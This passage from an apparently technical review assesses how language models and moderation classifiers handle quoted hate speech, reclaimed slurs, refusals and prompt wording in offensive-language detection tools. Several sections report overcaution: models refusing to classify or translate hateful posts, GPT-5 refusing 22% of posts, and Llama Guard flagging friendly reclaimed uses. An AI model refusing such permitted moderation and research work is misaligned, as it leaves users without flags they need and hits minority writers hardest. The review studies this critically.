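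The researchers gave the models two separate tasks. In one, the model decided whether a text used hateful language or mentioned it. In the other, it decided whether the text was hate speech. The GPT models answered with a single letter, so they could not reason first. These are results for the second task:

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
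| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, trained on hate speech | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate, at 9%, but the margin of error was five percentage points, so it may not have been better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at leaving replies unflagged.

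When asked to tell use from mention, GPT-4 did worse on the replies and mistook 20% of them for uses. It therefore classed some replies as harmless while mistaking their mentions of hateful language for uses. The two errors still tended to occur together. Across hate speech and a parallel test on misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 5% of the others. This does not prove that one error causes the other, because a confusingly written reply could cause both.

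GPT-4's error rate also depended on the group under discussion. It wrongly flagged 12% of the replies about Jewish people but only 1% of those about women.

GPT-4 seemed to do worse on replies with quotation marks, flagging 29% of them compared with 7% of the others. These percentages are consistent with two replies out of seven and six out of 83, which is very little evidence. Gligorić and colleagues found a similar gap for misinformation, and suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If so, the models may have reacted to the harsher words in the quotes.

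The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through the prompt. Adding a definition of use and mention, with an instruction that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, reduced wrong flags on the replies from 8.89% to 5.41%. Labelled examples without the instruction reduced them to 5.02%. The full prompt combined all three with an instruction to classify the text as use or mention before judging whether it was hateful. It reduced wrong flags to 1.55%, while the share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

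This is a good result for a change that needs no training. But experts wrote the replies and usually made their disagreement plain. The published examples also repeat hateful claims more often than slurs, so the study is only indirect evidence about flagged words.

Commercial moderation services had the same problem as research models. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services between March and August 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and found that they flagged too much counterspeech.

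### Tests from 2026

At least one model more recent than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 makes the same mistake. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026 on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short English test cases. In 173 of them, the writer quotes hate speech to challenge it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of these, or 16%, although its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) was 95% on the whole collection.

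The model also gave a brief reason for each verdict, in one case that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". If the stated reasons are accurate, the model recognised the quotations and flagged them anyway. The prompt had no rule about quotations, so the model may have applied a stricter standard than HateCheck does. An instruction could correct that more easily than it could correct a failure to understand the sentence. Unlike GPT-4's errors, these errors were spread evenly across the groups. Wang and Song give no separate figures for the other three models on these texts, so the 16% may not be typical.

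*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. The test includes 72 pairs of sentences that share a slur against women, such as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". Only the first counts as misogynistic. A rule that flags every slur gets half of the sentences right. The best of five simple trained classifiers got 93% of the sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs.

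An unnamed frontier language model made no errors. The researchers call this an optimistic ceiling because the model had already seen the test's design and because the sentences are clean and formulaic.

The labels are also questionable. The writer of "She was called [slur]" may be the woman's friend, reporting what happened to her. The language model gave the expected answer for such sentences but marked two sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to flag victims' reports unless they say the insult was wrong.

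Neither of these studies repeated the experiment with prompts that teach the distinction, so it is unclear how much such prompts help current models.

### DETOEX's instruction on quotations

Liartis and colleagues ran into the same error while developing DETOEX. Both the term route and the whole-text route flagged quotations in several cases, and news headlines were a particular problem. They therefore told the model in both prompts that hateful language in a quotation or paraphrase should affect the verdict "significantly less or not at all". After that, the error seemed to disappear.

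As with the reasoning steps, DETOEX relied on small samples and did not count the wrongly flagged quotations before and after the change. It also reports no separate accuracy figures for quotations in its main test, so its high precision in English and French does not show how well the model handles them. In the 2024 experiment, an instruction and definition without examples or reasoning removed only about two fifths of GPT-4's wrong flags. DETOEX used a newer model and made it reason in steps on the term route, so its instruction may well have worked better, but it is unlikely to have removed every error.

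The wording also lets the model choose between "less" and "not at all", which can lead to different verdicts. It does not distinguish a journalist who quotes a slur from a supporter who repeats it with approval.

The DE-BIAS prompt could include a similar sentence at almost no cost, though it would only affect ambiguous terms.

### When the model reacts to the content

Safety training can make a model refuse offensive text even when the user has a good reason to submit it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates posts into English before checking them for toxicity. Llama 3 sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, which left the toxicity classifier with nothing to classify. A model trained further for translation refused less often. The DETOEX team had similar trouble with the standard Llama 3.1 8B and chose Hermes 3, a less restricted variant.

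A refusal can also cause a missed flag. The 2024 version of the DE-BIAS tool dropped a flag when the model's answer was unclear, so it would have dropped the flag on any passage the model refused to judge.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, from Vicuna to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1,357 harmful texts with ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising them. On average, OpenAI's moderation software classified 51% of the translations and 40% of the summaries as harmful. The models produced harmful output least often when the text was hate speech, on an average of 0.9 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence.

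Chu and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful text as a failure, citing a code of ethics that requires professional translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) instead counts it as an error when a model refuses to translate sensitive text or analyse its sentiment. The two studies could therefore score the same refusal in opposite ways.

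In a further experiment, Chu and colleagues told six older models to check whether each of 94 hateful texts was safe before translating it. The share of harmful translations fell from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and was below 5% for the other five models. The models could evidently recognise hateful content, but often acted on it only when the prompt told them to look for it.

Neither version of the prompt explained why the user wanted the translation, so a historian studying propaganda and an extremist spreading it would have sent the same request. The safety check directed the models to the content but gave them no information about its purpose. A similar instruction in a detection prompt might increase wrong flags on quotations, because a quoted slur is still offensive content. To recognise a mention, the model needs to consider what the writer is doing with the word.

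A model that translates a hateful text may still classify it correctly, so the 51% is not an error rate for detection. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a translation passes the hateful text on to new readers.

### Quotations that still do harm

An instruction to disregard quotations makes sense only if quoting a slur is usually harmless, and some people dispute this. A headline that prints the f-word in full may hurt a gay reader, and "homophobic slur" would have conveyed the same news. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether outsiders may mention certain slurs at all, especially when a milder wording is available. They also warn that writers can use mention to disguise their views and counterspeech to harass their opponents.

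The first objection is a good reason to ask whether a slur is mentioned separately from whether the mention is acceptable, but not to treat every mention as abuse. The victim's report in the list above contains the same hurtful word as the headline, so a rule against hurtful mentions would silence the victim.

A more serious difficulty is that people can use quotation as a pretext. Someone who posts "just quoting my uncle" above a slur every day is probably using the slur derogatorily, but each post looks like a quotation. The evidence is in the user's other posts, which the model does not receive. Anyone who knew the rule about quotations could try to exploit it in this way. The 2024 experiment does not show how well the improved prompt handles such cases, because its hateful statements were undisguised.

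How much this distinction matters depends on what happens to flagged text. A museum that adds explanations beside flagged words can reasonably flag many mentions. Visitors who read the former title of Maris's portrait may want to know what is wrong with it, even if the record only quotes the title. For this purpose, the model should judge whether a reader needs an explanation, which would not be the case for a dictionary entry that already explains the offence.

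Hiding a text behind a warning is more intrusive. It may suit a headline that prints a slur in full, but a victim may resent seeing their own account treated like the abuse it describes.

Removing a post requires much stronger evidence that the writer is disparaging somebody than adding an explanation does. If a platform deleted everything that MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged, and the model made errors at the same rate as on HateCheck, the platform would delete about one in six replies that quote hate speech to challenge it. If the platform only added explanations, the same errors would put a note beside a word that the writer had already condemned. Hartmann and colleagues list intermediate measures, including holding a post temporarily and excluding it from recommendations. A hold would give a moderator time to read the user's other posts and decide whether the uncle was a pretext.

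## Can the model recognise reclaimed slurs?

Suppose somebody posts *The f—s are taking over the dance floor tonight*. The post is probably affectionate if the writer is a gay man out with his friends, but contemptuous if he is a stranger who resents the crowd in his local bar. The slur means gay men in both cases. Neither a model nor a human reader could tell which reading is right from the post alone, because it doesn't show who wrote it.

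Reclaimed slurs are harder to recognise than other difficult cases because their meaning depends on who is speaking, which people rarely state, especially among friends who already know. The annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* were much more willing to report a post when they imagined that an outsider had written it. Other difficult cases leave more evidence in the text. A caption about a motor race tends to mention cars or drivers, and someone who quotes a slur usually attributes it or comments on it.

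In some posts, the speaker identifies as a member of the group the slur targets, as in *Proud f— since 1987*. How well a model can recognise reclaimed slurs therefore depends largely on how common such posts are.

### An audit of nine systems

*Policy Over Purpose* tested nine systems on the 300 IYKYK posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. Four are general language models, four are models built for moderation, and the ninth is Perspective, the older toxicity classifier. Perspective is due to shut down, and the researchers wanted to know whether newer systems could replace it.

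| System | Type | Source of the verdict | Effect of added definitions on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | The model's answer | Rose |
| Gemma 2 | General | The model's answer | Rose |
| Llama 3 | General | The model's answer | Fell |
| WildChat | General | The model's answer | Fell |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Moderation | The model's answer | Rose |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Moderation | Probability of a policy violation above 0.5 counts as derogatory | Rose |
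| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation | "Unsafe" counts as derogatory | Not tested |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Moderation | "Harmful request" counts as derogatory | Not tested |
| Perspective | Older classifier | Identity-attack score above 0.7 counts as derogatory | Not tested |

The researchers compared each verdict with the majority view of the community annotators, who had assumed that the post's author belonged to the group. They merged the two kinds of reclamation, pride and camaraderie, into one label, and counted a post as derogatory if the majority had chosen neither. This is crude, because a post that quotes a slur or uses the British slang word for a cigarette is neither reclaimed nor derogatory.

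They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, only Llama 3 had a positive kappa, at 0.04. A model that called half the posts reclaimed would agree with the annotators on half of them by chance, so for that model a kappa of 0.30 would mean agreement on 65% of the posts, and −0.10 would mean 45%.

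About 59% of the posts were reclaimed by the majority's standard, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of about 0.59. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only when the prompt contained definitions.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and missed a few derogatory ones. Its accuracy was therefore 0.37, slightly below the 0.41 it would have reached by flagging everything. Its developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so this result does not mean that it fails at that task, but it would be a very poor choice for a social network.

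Llama Guard 3 has a public policy that defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of their personal characteristics. Read literally, this does not cover a friendly remark within a group, but the model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. It almost always categorised them as hate, as it did derogatory posts. A platform that chose the model for its written policy would not get the behaviour the policy describes.

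Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, while WildGuard did worse than WildChat. GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and the two Llama models scored almost the same.

The comparison between systems is rough. Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Perspective do not normally judge whether a slur is reclaimed, so the researchers had to convert their outputs for the comparison. Omni-Moderation's results are puzzling because it returns scores for categories such as hate and harassment, but the researchers also report written verdicts and reasons from it, through what they call an "integrated configuration". These verdicts were much like GPT-4o's, so they may be poor evidence about the scores. The scores were often high for reclaimed posts, and many posts that used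 the b-word derogatorily had hate scores near zero.

All the language models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might detect subtler signs of friendliness or hostility, but it would still have no information about who wrote the post about the dance floor.

### What happened when the prompt included definitions

The researchers gave the four general models and Omni-Moderation two versions of the prompt. The first version told the model to act as a moderation assistant and say whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, describe the context it appeared in, and explain its answer.

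The second version gave the model the role of an expert in sociolinguistics. It defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity within the community, and derogatory use as disparaging or showing a low opinion. It also defined eight contexts, such as quotation and sarcasm. For ShieldGemma, which works from a written policy, the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy.

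F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. When the definitions changed a Gemma 2 verdict, the new verdict was right more often than not for all three slurs. For Llama 3 and WildChat, it was usually wrong.

The second prompt both added definitions and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, so some of the improvement may have come from the assumption rather than the definitions. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the first prompt did not mention it. Testing a third prompt with the assumption and no definitions would have separated the two effects. A platform cannot simply copy the second prompt, because many people who post the n-word are not Black.

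ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its judgement may not have improved, because labelling more posts as reclaimed can raise F1 by itself. With 59% of posts reclaimed, a program that ignored the text and labelled posts at random would have an F1 of about 0.45 if it labelled 36% of them as reclaimed, and about 0.64 if it labelled 70%. If it labelled every post as reclaimed, its F1 would be 0.74.

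Something similar happened to ShieldGemma. The added statement lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more posts of both kinds dropped below the threshold of 0.5. F1 rose because most of the posts were reclaimed. The larger drop for reclaimed posts was not consistent across slurs, which makes it weak evidence of better judgement. For the n-word, the drop was 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and for the b-word, it was larger for derogatory posts. On a platform where most uses are hostile, the same change could mainly let more insults through.

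The definitions also changed the models' reasons. Without them, the reasons for calling a b-word post reclaimed often contained "affectionately" and "playful", and some referred to emojis. With them, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" dominated the reasons for all three slurs. "Reclamatory" appeared only in the second prompt, yet it became the most characteristic word in the reasons for calling n-word posts *derogatory*.

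Repeating a definition is not in itself a mistake, and DETOEX tells its model to use the wording of the vocabulary. But when a model's reason is that a post "expresses camaraderie", it may only be restating the test it was supposed to apply, without identifying anything in the post that meets it. A moderator should not treat such a reason as separate evidence for the verdict.

More instructions can also make a weak model less accurate. WildChat identified the right context for 28% of posts with the first prompt but 5% with the second, because it used only three of the eight categories. Gemma 2 improved from 25% to 41% overall but fell from 41% to 23% on the b-word.

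### What this means for issue descriptions

An issue description for "race" gives the model two meanings to compare with the rest of the caption. A description of the f-word could include both its use as an insult to gay men and its use by some gay men for themselves and their friends. This background is accurate and useful, but applying it depends on knowing who the speaker is, and the model can't check that from the post about the dance floor.

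According to DETOEX's vocabulary entry for the b-word, affectionate use is generally inappropriate for people outside the communities that have reclaimed it. Liartis and colleagues also tell the model to be lenient when "members of the same community" use a term in an empowering way. But the model receives only the text, so it must infer membership from the writing or guess.

Only the prompt for the term route includes the instruction on reclaimed language. The whole-text prompt covers some of the same cases because it includes an instruction to distinguish people who describe themselves or their own community from people who target others. But the whole-text route can still flag a friendly use that the term route has cleared.

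A description can still help when the text contains a clue. In *Proud f— since 1987*, the writer applies the word to himself, and a model given a description of reclamation can treat that as evidence that the use is not derogatory. Editors should therefore describe how reclaimed uses tend to appear in writing, for example in self-description or the name of a community event. They should not expect the description to settle cases that differ only in who is speaking.

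Museum records are easier to judge in one respect, because they often name the speaker. A hypothetical record titled *D—s on the March* might list a lesbian activist group as its creator. The DE-BIAS prompt contains only the title, so the model isn't given the creator, even though the museum has that information. Adding the creator field would be a small change and would not require anyone to guess a private person's identity.

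### Differences between communities

In *Policy Over Purpose*, the systems generally did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. The researchers conclude that these errors disproportionately burden Black users. They note that people from many groups now use the b-word casually, so friendly examples may be more familiar to the models. The models' stated reasons are consistent with this explanation. When given no definitions, the models mentioned women and LGBTQ people for the b-word and f-word, but wrote vaguely of "communities" for the n-word.

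The labels may also explain the low kappas for the n-word. The IYKYK annotators agreed no better than chance on whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed. Another panel could easily have produced different majority labels, and even an excellent model would have had a kappa near zero against such labels. Annotators agreed most about reclamation of the b-word, and the models also did best on that word. The kappas alone cannot be used to distinguish a model's bias from the effect of unreliable labels.

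With only 100 posts per slur, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Llama Guard flags a high proportion of posts that reclaim the n-word and f-word, which is stronger evidence of unequal treatment. Even if the labels were wrong for many posts, the model would still be flagging most of what Black and gay users write with these words.

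### A competition in three languages

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, held in early 2026 at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Nineteen teams competed to detect reclaimed LGBTQ terms in 4,983 social media posts. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance the panels by gender and by whether people identified as LGBTQ. Teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest.

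The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts. The post counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the collection | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotators' alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, text only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
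| Reclaimed test posts the winner found | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |
| Other test posts it called reclaimed | 15 | 28 | 45 |
| Best macro F1 with author biographies | 0.90 | 0.74 | No biographies |

The English score of 0.64 is the average of 0.93 for other posts and only 0.35 for reclaimed ones. The winning system missed almost two thirds of the reclaimed posts, and two thirds of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were not reclaimed uses.

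This gap also appears within a single team's results. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, used the same method for all three languages and got an F1 for reclaimed posts of 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. They blame the small number of reclaimed examples. Problems with the English labels may matter just as much, given how little the annotators agreed. In one post labelled reclaimed, the writer claims to use the anti-transgender slur only when working on cars. That looks like a joke using the harmless abbreviation for a transmission, so the label is hard to justify.

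Italian was easier partly because the flagged word alone was often enough to predict the label, so a program could score well by learning which words go with which label. One common slur for gay men has a playful respelling with two letters swapped, and in the test posts the respelled forms were always reclaimed. "Trans", which is not a slur, appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and five that were.

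*MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) describes a simple program that came second in Italian. It counts words and short sequences of letters, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and learns which of them tend to appear in posts that reclaim a slur. Its macro F1 was 0.896, just behind the winner's 0.898.

The same team also prompted two small Qwen language models without training them on the posts. On 218 tweets held back from training, the smaller model labelled all but two as reclaimed and had a macro F1 of 0.17. The larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 0.43. Results from small models without this training are weak evidence of what a large model can do, but some detection tools run on models of about this size.

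The system closest to a disambiguation module with issue descriptions won the English contest. Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE*, built a database of reclaimed terms and their typical contexts. They gave this information and similar example posts to Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2025. In Spanish, the system found 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts but wrongly labelled 116 others. In Italian, it ranked 22nd of 24 entries, well behind the program that counts words. The extra information did not make up for the lack of training on the Italian data, where much depended on local spelling and word choice.

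MultiPRIDE also tests something different from the audit, because its "not reclaimed" label covers neutral statements, news and political argument as well as insults. A system can correctly label a tweet about transgender rights as "not reclaimed" yet be unable to tell a friendly use of a slur from a hostile one.

### Does information about the author help?

In a second part of the competition, teams could use the authors' profile biographies in Italian and Spanish. This should have helped if the main difficulty is not knowing who is speaking. Of the 24 systems with scores for both versions of the task, including the organisers' own baselines, nine improved with biographies and 15 got worse. The largest improvement was about 0.03.

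Several teams blamed the content of the biographies. Many contain only remarks such as "Music lover" or the name of a city, and combining them with the tweet can make useful words harder for a system to pick out. Before the contest, adding biographies had also lowered Crescenzi and colleagues' score on the held-back tweets from 0.96 to 0.90.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether each tweet and its author's biography suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ community or supported it. They trained one classifier to reproduce these judgements and combined it with another trained to detect reclaimed use. On their development data, the combined system averaged 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier. Neither difference was statistically significant.

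One reason is that members of a community do not always reclaim the slurs used against it. DeepSeek judged about 40% of the Italian authors to be affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the tweets used slurs in a reclaimed way. A gay man may quote an insult, discuss a law or insult another gay man. DeepSeek also judged affiliation from the same tweets and biographies that the ordinary classifier received, so its judgements added little new information.

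The speaker's identity may still matter, but these results show that a short biography is a poor way to discover it. Tedeschini and Fasulo also mention that guessing raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. A bisexual woman whose profile mentions only football could lose a post that would have stayed up if she had a rainbow flag beside her name. A hostile user could add the flag to avoid detection.

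### Are the words of a post enough?

Liartis and colleagues tested DETOEX without any information about who wrote the texts. They argue that platforms often lack this information and that the cues in a text are "often sufficient" to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory use. The cues they list are tone, the target of the remark, sentence structure and explicit references. They think the distinction depends on the writer only in some edge cases.

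The Italian results support this argument. The annotators agreed fairly well, and a program that only counted words and letters found 113 of the 139 reclaimed test posts. Adding biographies barely improved the best scores. If most reclaimed posts resemble these, a model can recognise them well enough without knowing the author.

But the organisers of MultiPRIDE had selected posts likely to contain clues. After searching for LGBTQ terms, they narrowed the results with words such as "pride", "rainbow" and "rights". This search would probably have missed a private joke about a dance floor. Ferrando and colleagues warn that systems may have learned these surface signs instead of recognising the writer's intention. The English results are also much less encouraging, even though the organisers filtered those posts in the same way.

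Tedeschini and Fasulo read Italian and Spanish tweets from the competition and concluded that the words alone are "often insufficient", because tweets tend to be short, ironic or ambiguous. This does not strictly contradict Liartis and colleagues, since neither group says how often the words are enough. Text is probably enough when people announce their pride in public and much less reliable when friends talk casually.

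DETOEX's test cannot show whether the model recognises reclaimed slurs. It has no separate results for them, and its annotators, like the model, saw only the text. If a gay man's joke looked like an insult, both could have mistaken it for one, and the test would have counted the flag as correct.

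## Which errors does the model make that a word list does not?

The disambiguation module in the DE-BIAS tool judges only words that string matching has already found. A wrong "yes" keeps a false flag that a word list would also have produced, so the errors the module adds are wrong "no" answers, which delete correct flags. A model that reads whole texts, like the one on DETOEX's second route, can also flag text that contains no listed word.

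Quotations and reclaimed slurs cause some of these errors. The table lists other causes.

| Cause | Example | String matching on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | The subject heading "Race" | Flags every such heading |
| Unusable answer | "Cannot be determined without context" | Keeps the flag |
| Refusal | A model declines to classify a hateful meme | Flags any listed word |
| Form of the question | A model's verdicts change when the answer options swap letters | Involves no question |
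| Over-reaction to a harmless word | A model calls a neutral meme hateful because it contains "Jewish" | No flag, unless the word is listed |
| Disregard of the prompt | A model accepts "deficit" as a description of autism, despite examples labelled offensive | Flags the word if it is listed |
| Unfamiliar language | A model trained on English examples does poorly on foreign slurs | Flags them if that language's list contains them |
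| Compression or a new version | The same text gets a different verdict | Same flags until someone changes the list or the language software |

### Too little text

Menis and Liartis warn that disambiguation is harder in subject headings, which may contain only one or two words. If a heading is just "Race", the model receives only that word and the vocabulary's explanation of it. Even if the record's title is "Grand Prix at Brooklands" and the photograph shows cars, the program doesn't send the model the title or the photograph.

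A heading of this kind also produces the same prompt each time it is used, so with randomness switched off, the model should give the same answer each time. Suppose an archive uses one such heading for 300 photographs of motor races and 200 records about supposed human races. If the model answers "no", the tool loses 200 correct flags, and if it answers "yes", the tool keeps 300 false ones, as string matching would. Even a perfect model could not separate the two groups, because the prompt contains nothing that distinguishes them.

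Rose and Liartis tell users that a flag can be correct for the text the tool analysed even when the image or another field shows that the word is harmless. In Europeana's test environment, each flag links to a preview of the whole record so that a cataloguer can check.

Longer texts can lack context too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight downloadable models 11,315 tweets that people had labelled as antisemitic or not. The labellers could look at attached images, links and replies, but the models received only the text. For some of the antisemitic tweets that the models missed, their explanations included requests for more context, and the researchers agreed that the text alone was not enough.

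### Answers the program cannot use

The DE-BIAS program needs a reply it can read as yes or no. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had trouble getting such replies early on, and reduced the problem by giving the prompt a rigid structure and stating the permitted answers. By default, the tool removes the flag after any reply it can't read as yes or no, so a badly formatted reply has the same effect as a "no".

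Patel and colleagues measured how often such faults occur. Their prompts asked for some free text, a summary and then a label of "Yes" or "No". They counted a reply as invalid if it was a refusal, ran past 2,048 tokens, or had another label, such as "Potentially" or "Ambiguous". Across five versions of the prompt, Gemma 3 12B gave invalid replies for 15.3% of the tweets, QwQ 32B for 5%, Llama 3.1 8B for 3.9% and Gemma 3 27B for 3.6%.

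A prompt that asks for a single word leaves less room for error, so these rates are probably too high for the DE-BIAS tool. Menis and Liartis report that their 2024 English prompt reliably produced valid answers, but they give no rates for the other languages.

A precision score would not reveal the flags lost to invalid replies if correct and false flags were lost in the same proportion. At Gemma 3 12B's rate of invalid replies, a tool with 870 correct flags would lose about 130 of them for reasons unrelated to what the flagged words meant.

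The best available reply is sometimes an invalid one, such as "Cannot be determined without context" for the heading "Race". The default setting treats that reply as evidence that the word is harmless.

The rate of invalid answers also depends on the prompt, and more guidance can prevent one kind but cause another. When Patel and colleagues guided the models through five steps, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell to 0.07%. But QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, exceeded the length limit mainly when the prompt contained a full definition of antisemitism with examples.

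### Refusals and safety training

Training a chat model to suppress hateful text does not make it better at detecting such text. But it is hard to find a model for detection that hasn't had this training, because developers usually combine it with training to answer questions. All seven models in the DE-BIAS comparison were instruction or chat versions.

The DETOEX team found Llama 3.1 8B too restricted, but in the DE-BIAS comparison it tied with Ministral 8B for the highest overall precision. The difference may be because catalogue descriptions are milder than hateful tweets, or because DETOEX asked for a written explanation of the hateful content while DE-BIAS asked for one word. Neither team tested either possibility. Llama may also have refused to judge some matches in DE-BIAS despite its high precision, since the tool would have removed the flags on those matches.

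Larger and newer models can also refuse to classify a post. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested models on posts that combine images and text. Most hardly ever refused, but OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 22.2% of the posts. The refused posts included plainly hateful ones as well as ones that used hate symbols in satire or condemnation. A procedure that gave the model the role of a judge reduced refusals to 6.5%.

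Refusals may affect some groups more than others. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the text was very toxic or targeted people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Classifying a text is a different task, so the pattern may not carry over. If it did, a tool that removes flags after refusals would be most likely to remove them from the most hateful passages. Word lists do well on these passages, because the harshest slurs are among the easiest terms to list.

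### The form of the question

Phrasing a question as yes-or-no can influence the model's answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, as people often do. Compared with a neutral question with two lettered answers, a yes-or-no version in English increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. For all but one model, "no" also became more common when the question asked whether the model disagreed, although "no" then had the opposite meaning.

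That study used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), whose own tests found that some newer models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten leading models in 1.35 million trials and found that the form of the answer often affected the verdict, though the effect differed between models.

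None of these studies tested offensive language, so they do not show how large the effect would be for flagged terms. In the DE-BIAS tool, a tendency to answer "no" would delete correct flags, while a tendency to answer "yes" would make the tool behave more like string matching but take much longer.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured how prompt wording affects models on a task closer to hate speech detection. Models answered "(A)" to flag a text as unsafe or "(B)" to leave it unflagged. Hu then either swapped the letters or reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. Each test had about 200 texts. Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts the model flagged, then the share of harmful texts it missed.

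| Model and test | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests that look dangerous, and dangerous ones | 97%, 0% | 33%, 3% | 49%, 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, moral and immoral actions | 26%, 6% | 4%, 46% | 30%, 6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, moral and immoral actions | 3%, 80% | 73%, 2% | 6%, 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless and harmful requests to chatbots | 12%, 27% | 6%, 33% | 13%, 30% |

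OLMo missed most of the immoral actions with the original answer letters, but flagged nearly everything after the letters were swapped. Llama's false alarms on the first test fell by two thirds when flagging a text meant answering "(B)", so much of its apparent strictness was a tendency to answer "(A)". In four of the twelve combinations of model and test, swapping the letters reversed whether misses or false alarms were more common. Rewording reversed this in one.

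Yet the same models' error rates barely changed in repeated runs with the same prompt. A tool that gives consistent results may therefore still depend on an arbitrary detail of the prompt. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, the kind that an institution might run on its own server, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

### Reacting to the wrong words

A language model, like string matching, can react to a word regardless of what the text means, and it can do this with words that are not on any list. One of Hu's tests contained statements about social groups, half of them harmless. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 94% of the harmless ones and Mistral 7B flagged 61%. Both flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. A list of slurs would not have flagged this remark, because it contains none.

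*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a neutral meme that two older image-reading models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified as hateful. The researchers attribute this to the word "Jewish". The DE-BIAS tool would send such a text to its model only if the text also contained an ambiguous vocabulary term. DETOEX's whole-text route has no such restriction, so a similar error there can create a new flag.

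In other cases, the model repeats a mistake that string matching would make. Patel and colleagues found tweets in which "likes" was mistyped as an antisemitic slur, and all eight models classified them as antisemitic. The models made the same mistake with a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the slur, even though the surrounding text in these tweets made the harmless meaning fairly clear. Since all the models failed together, comparing their answers would not have exposed the error.

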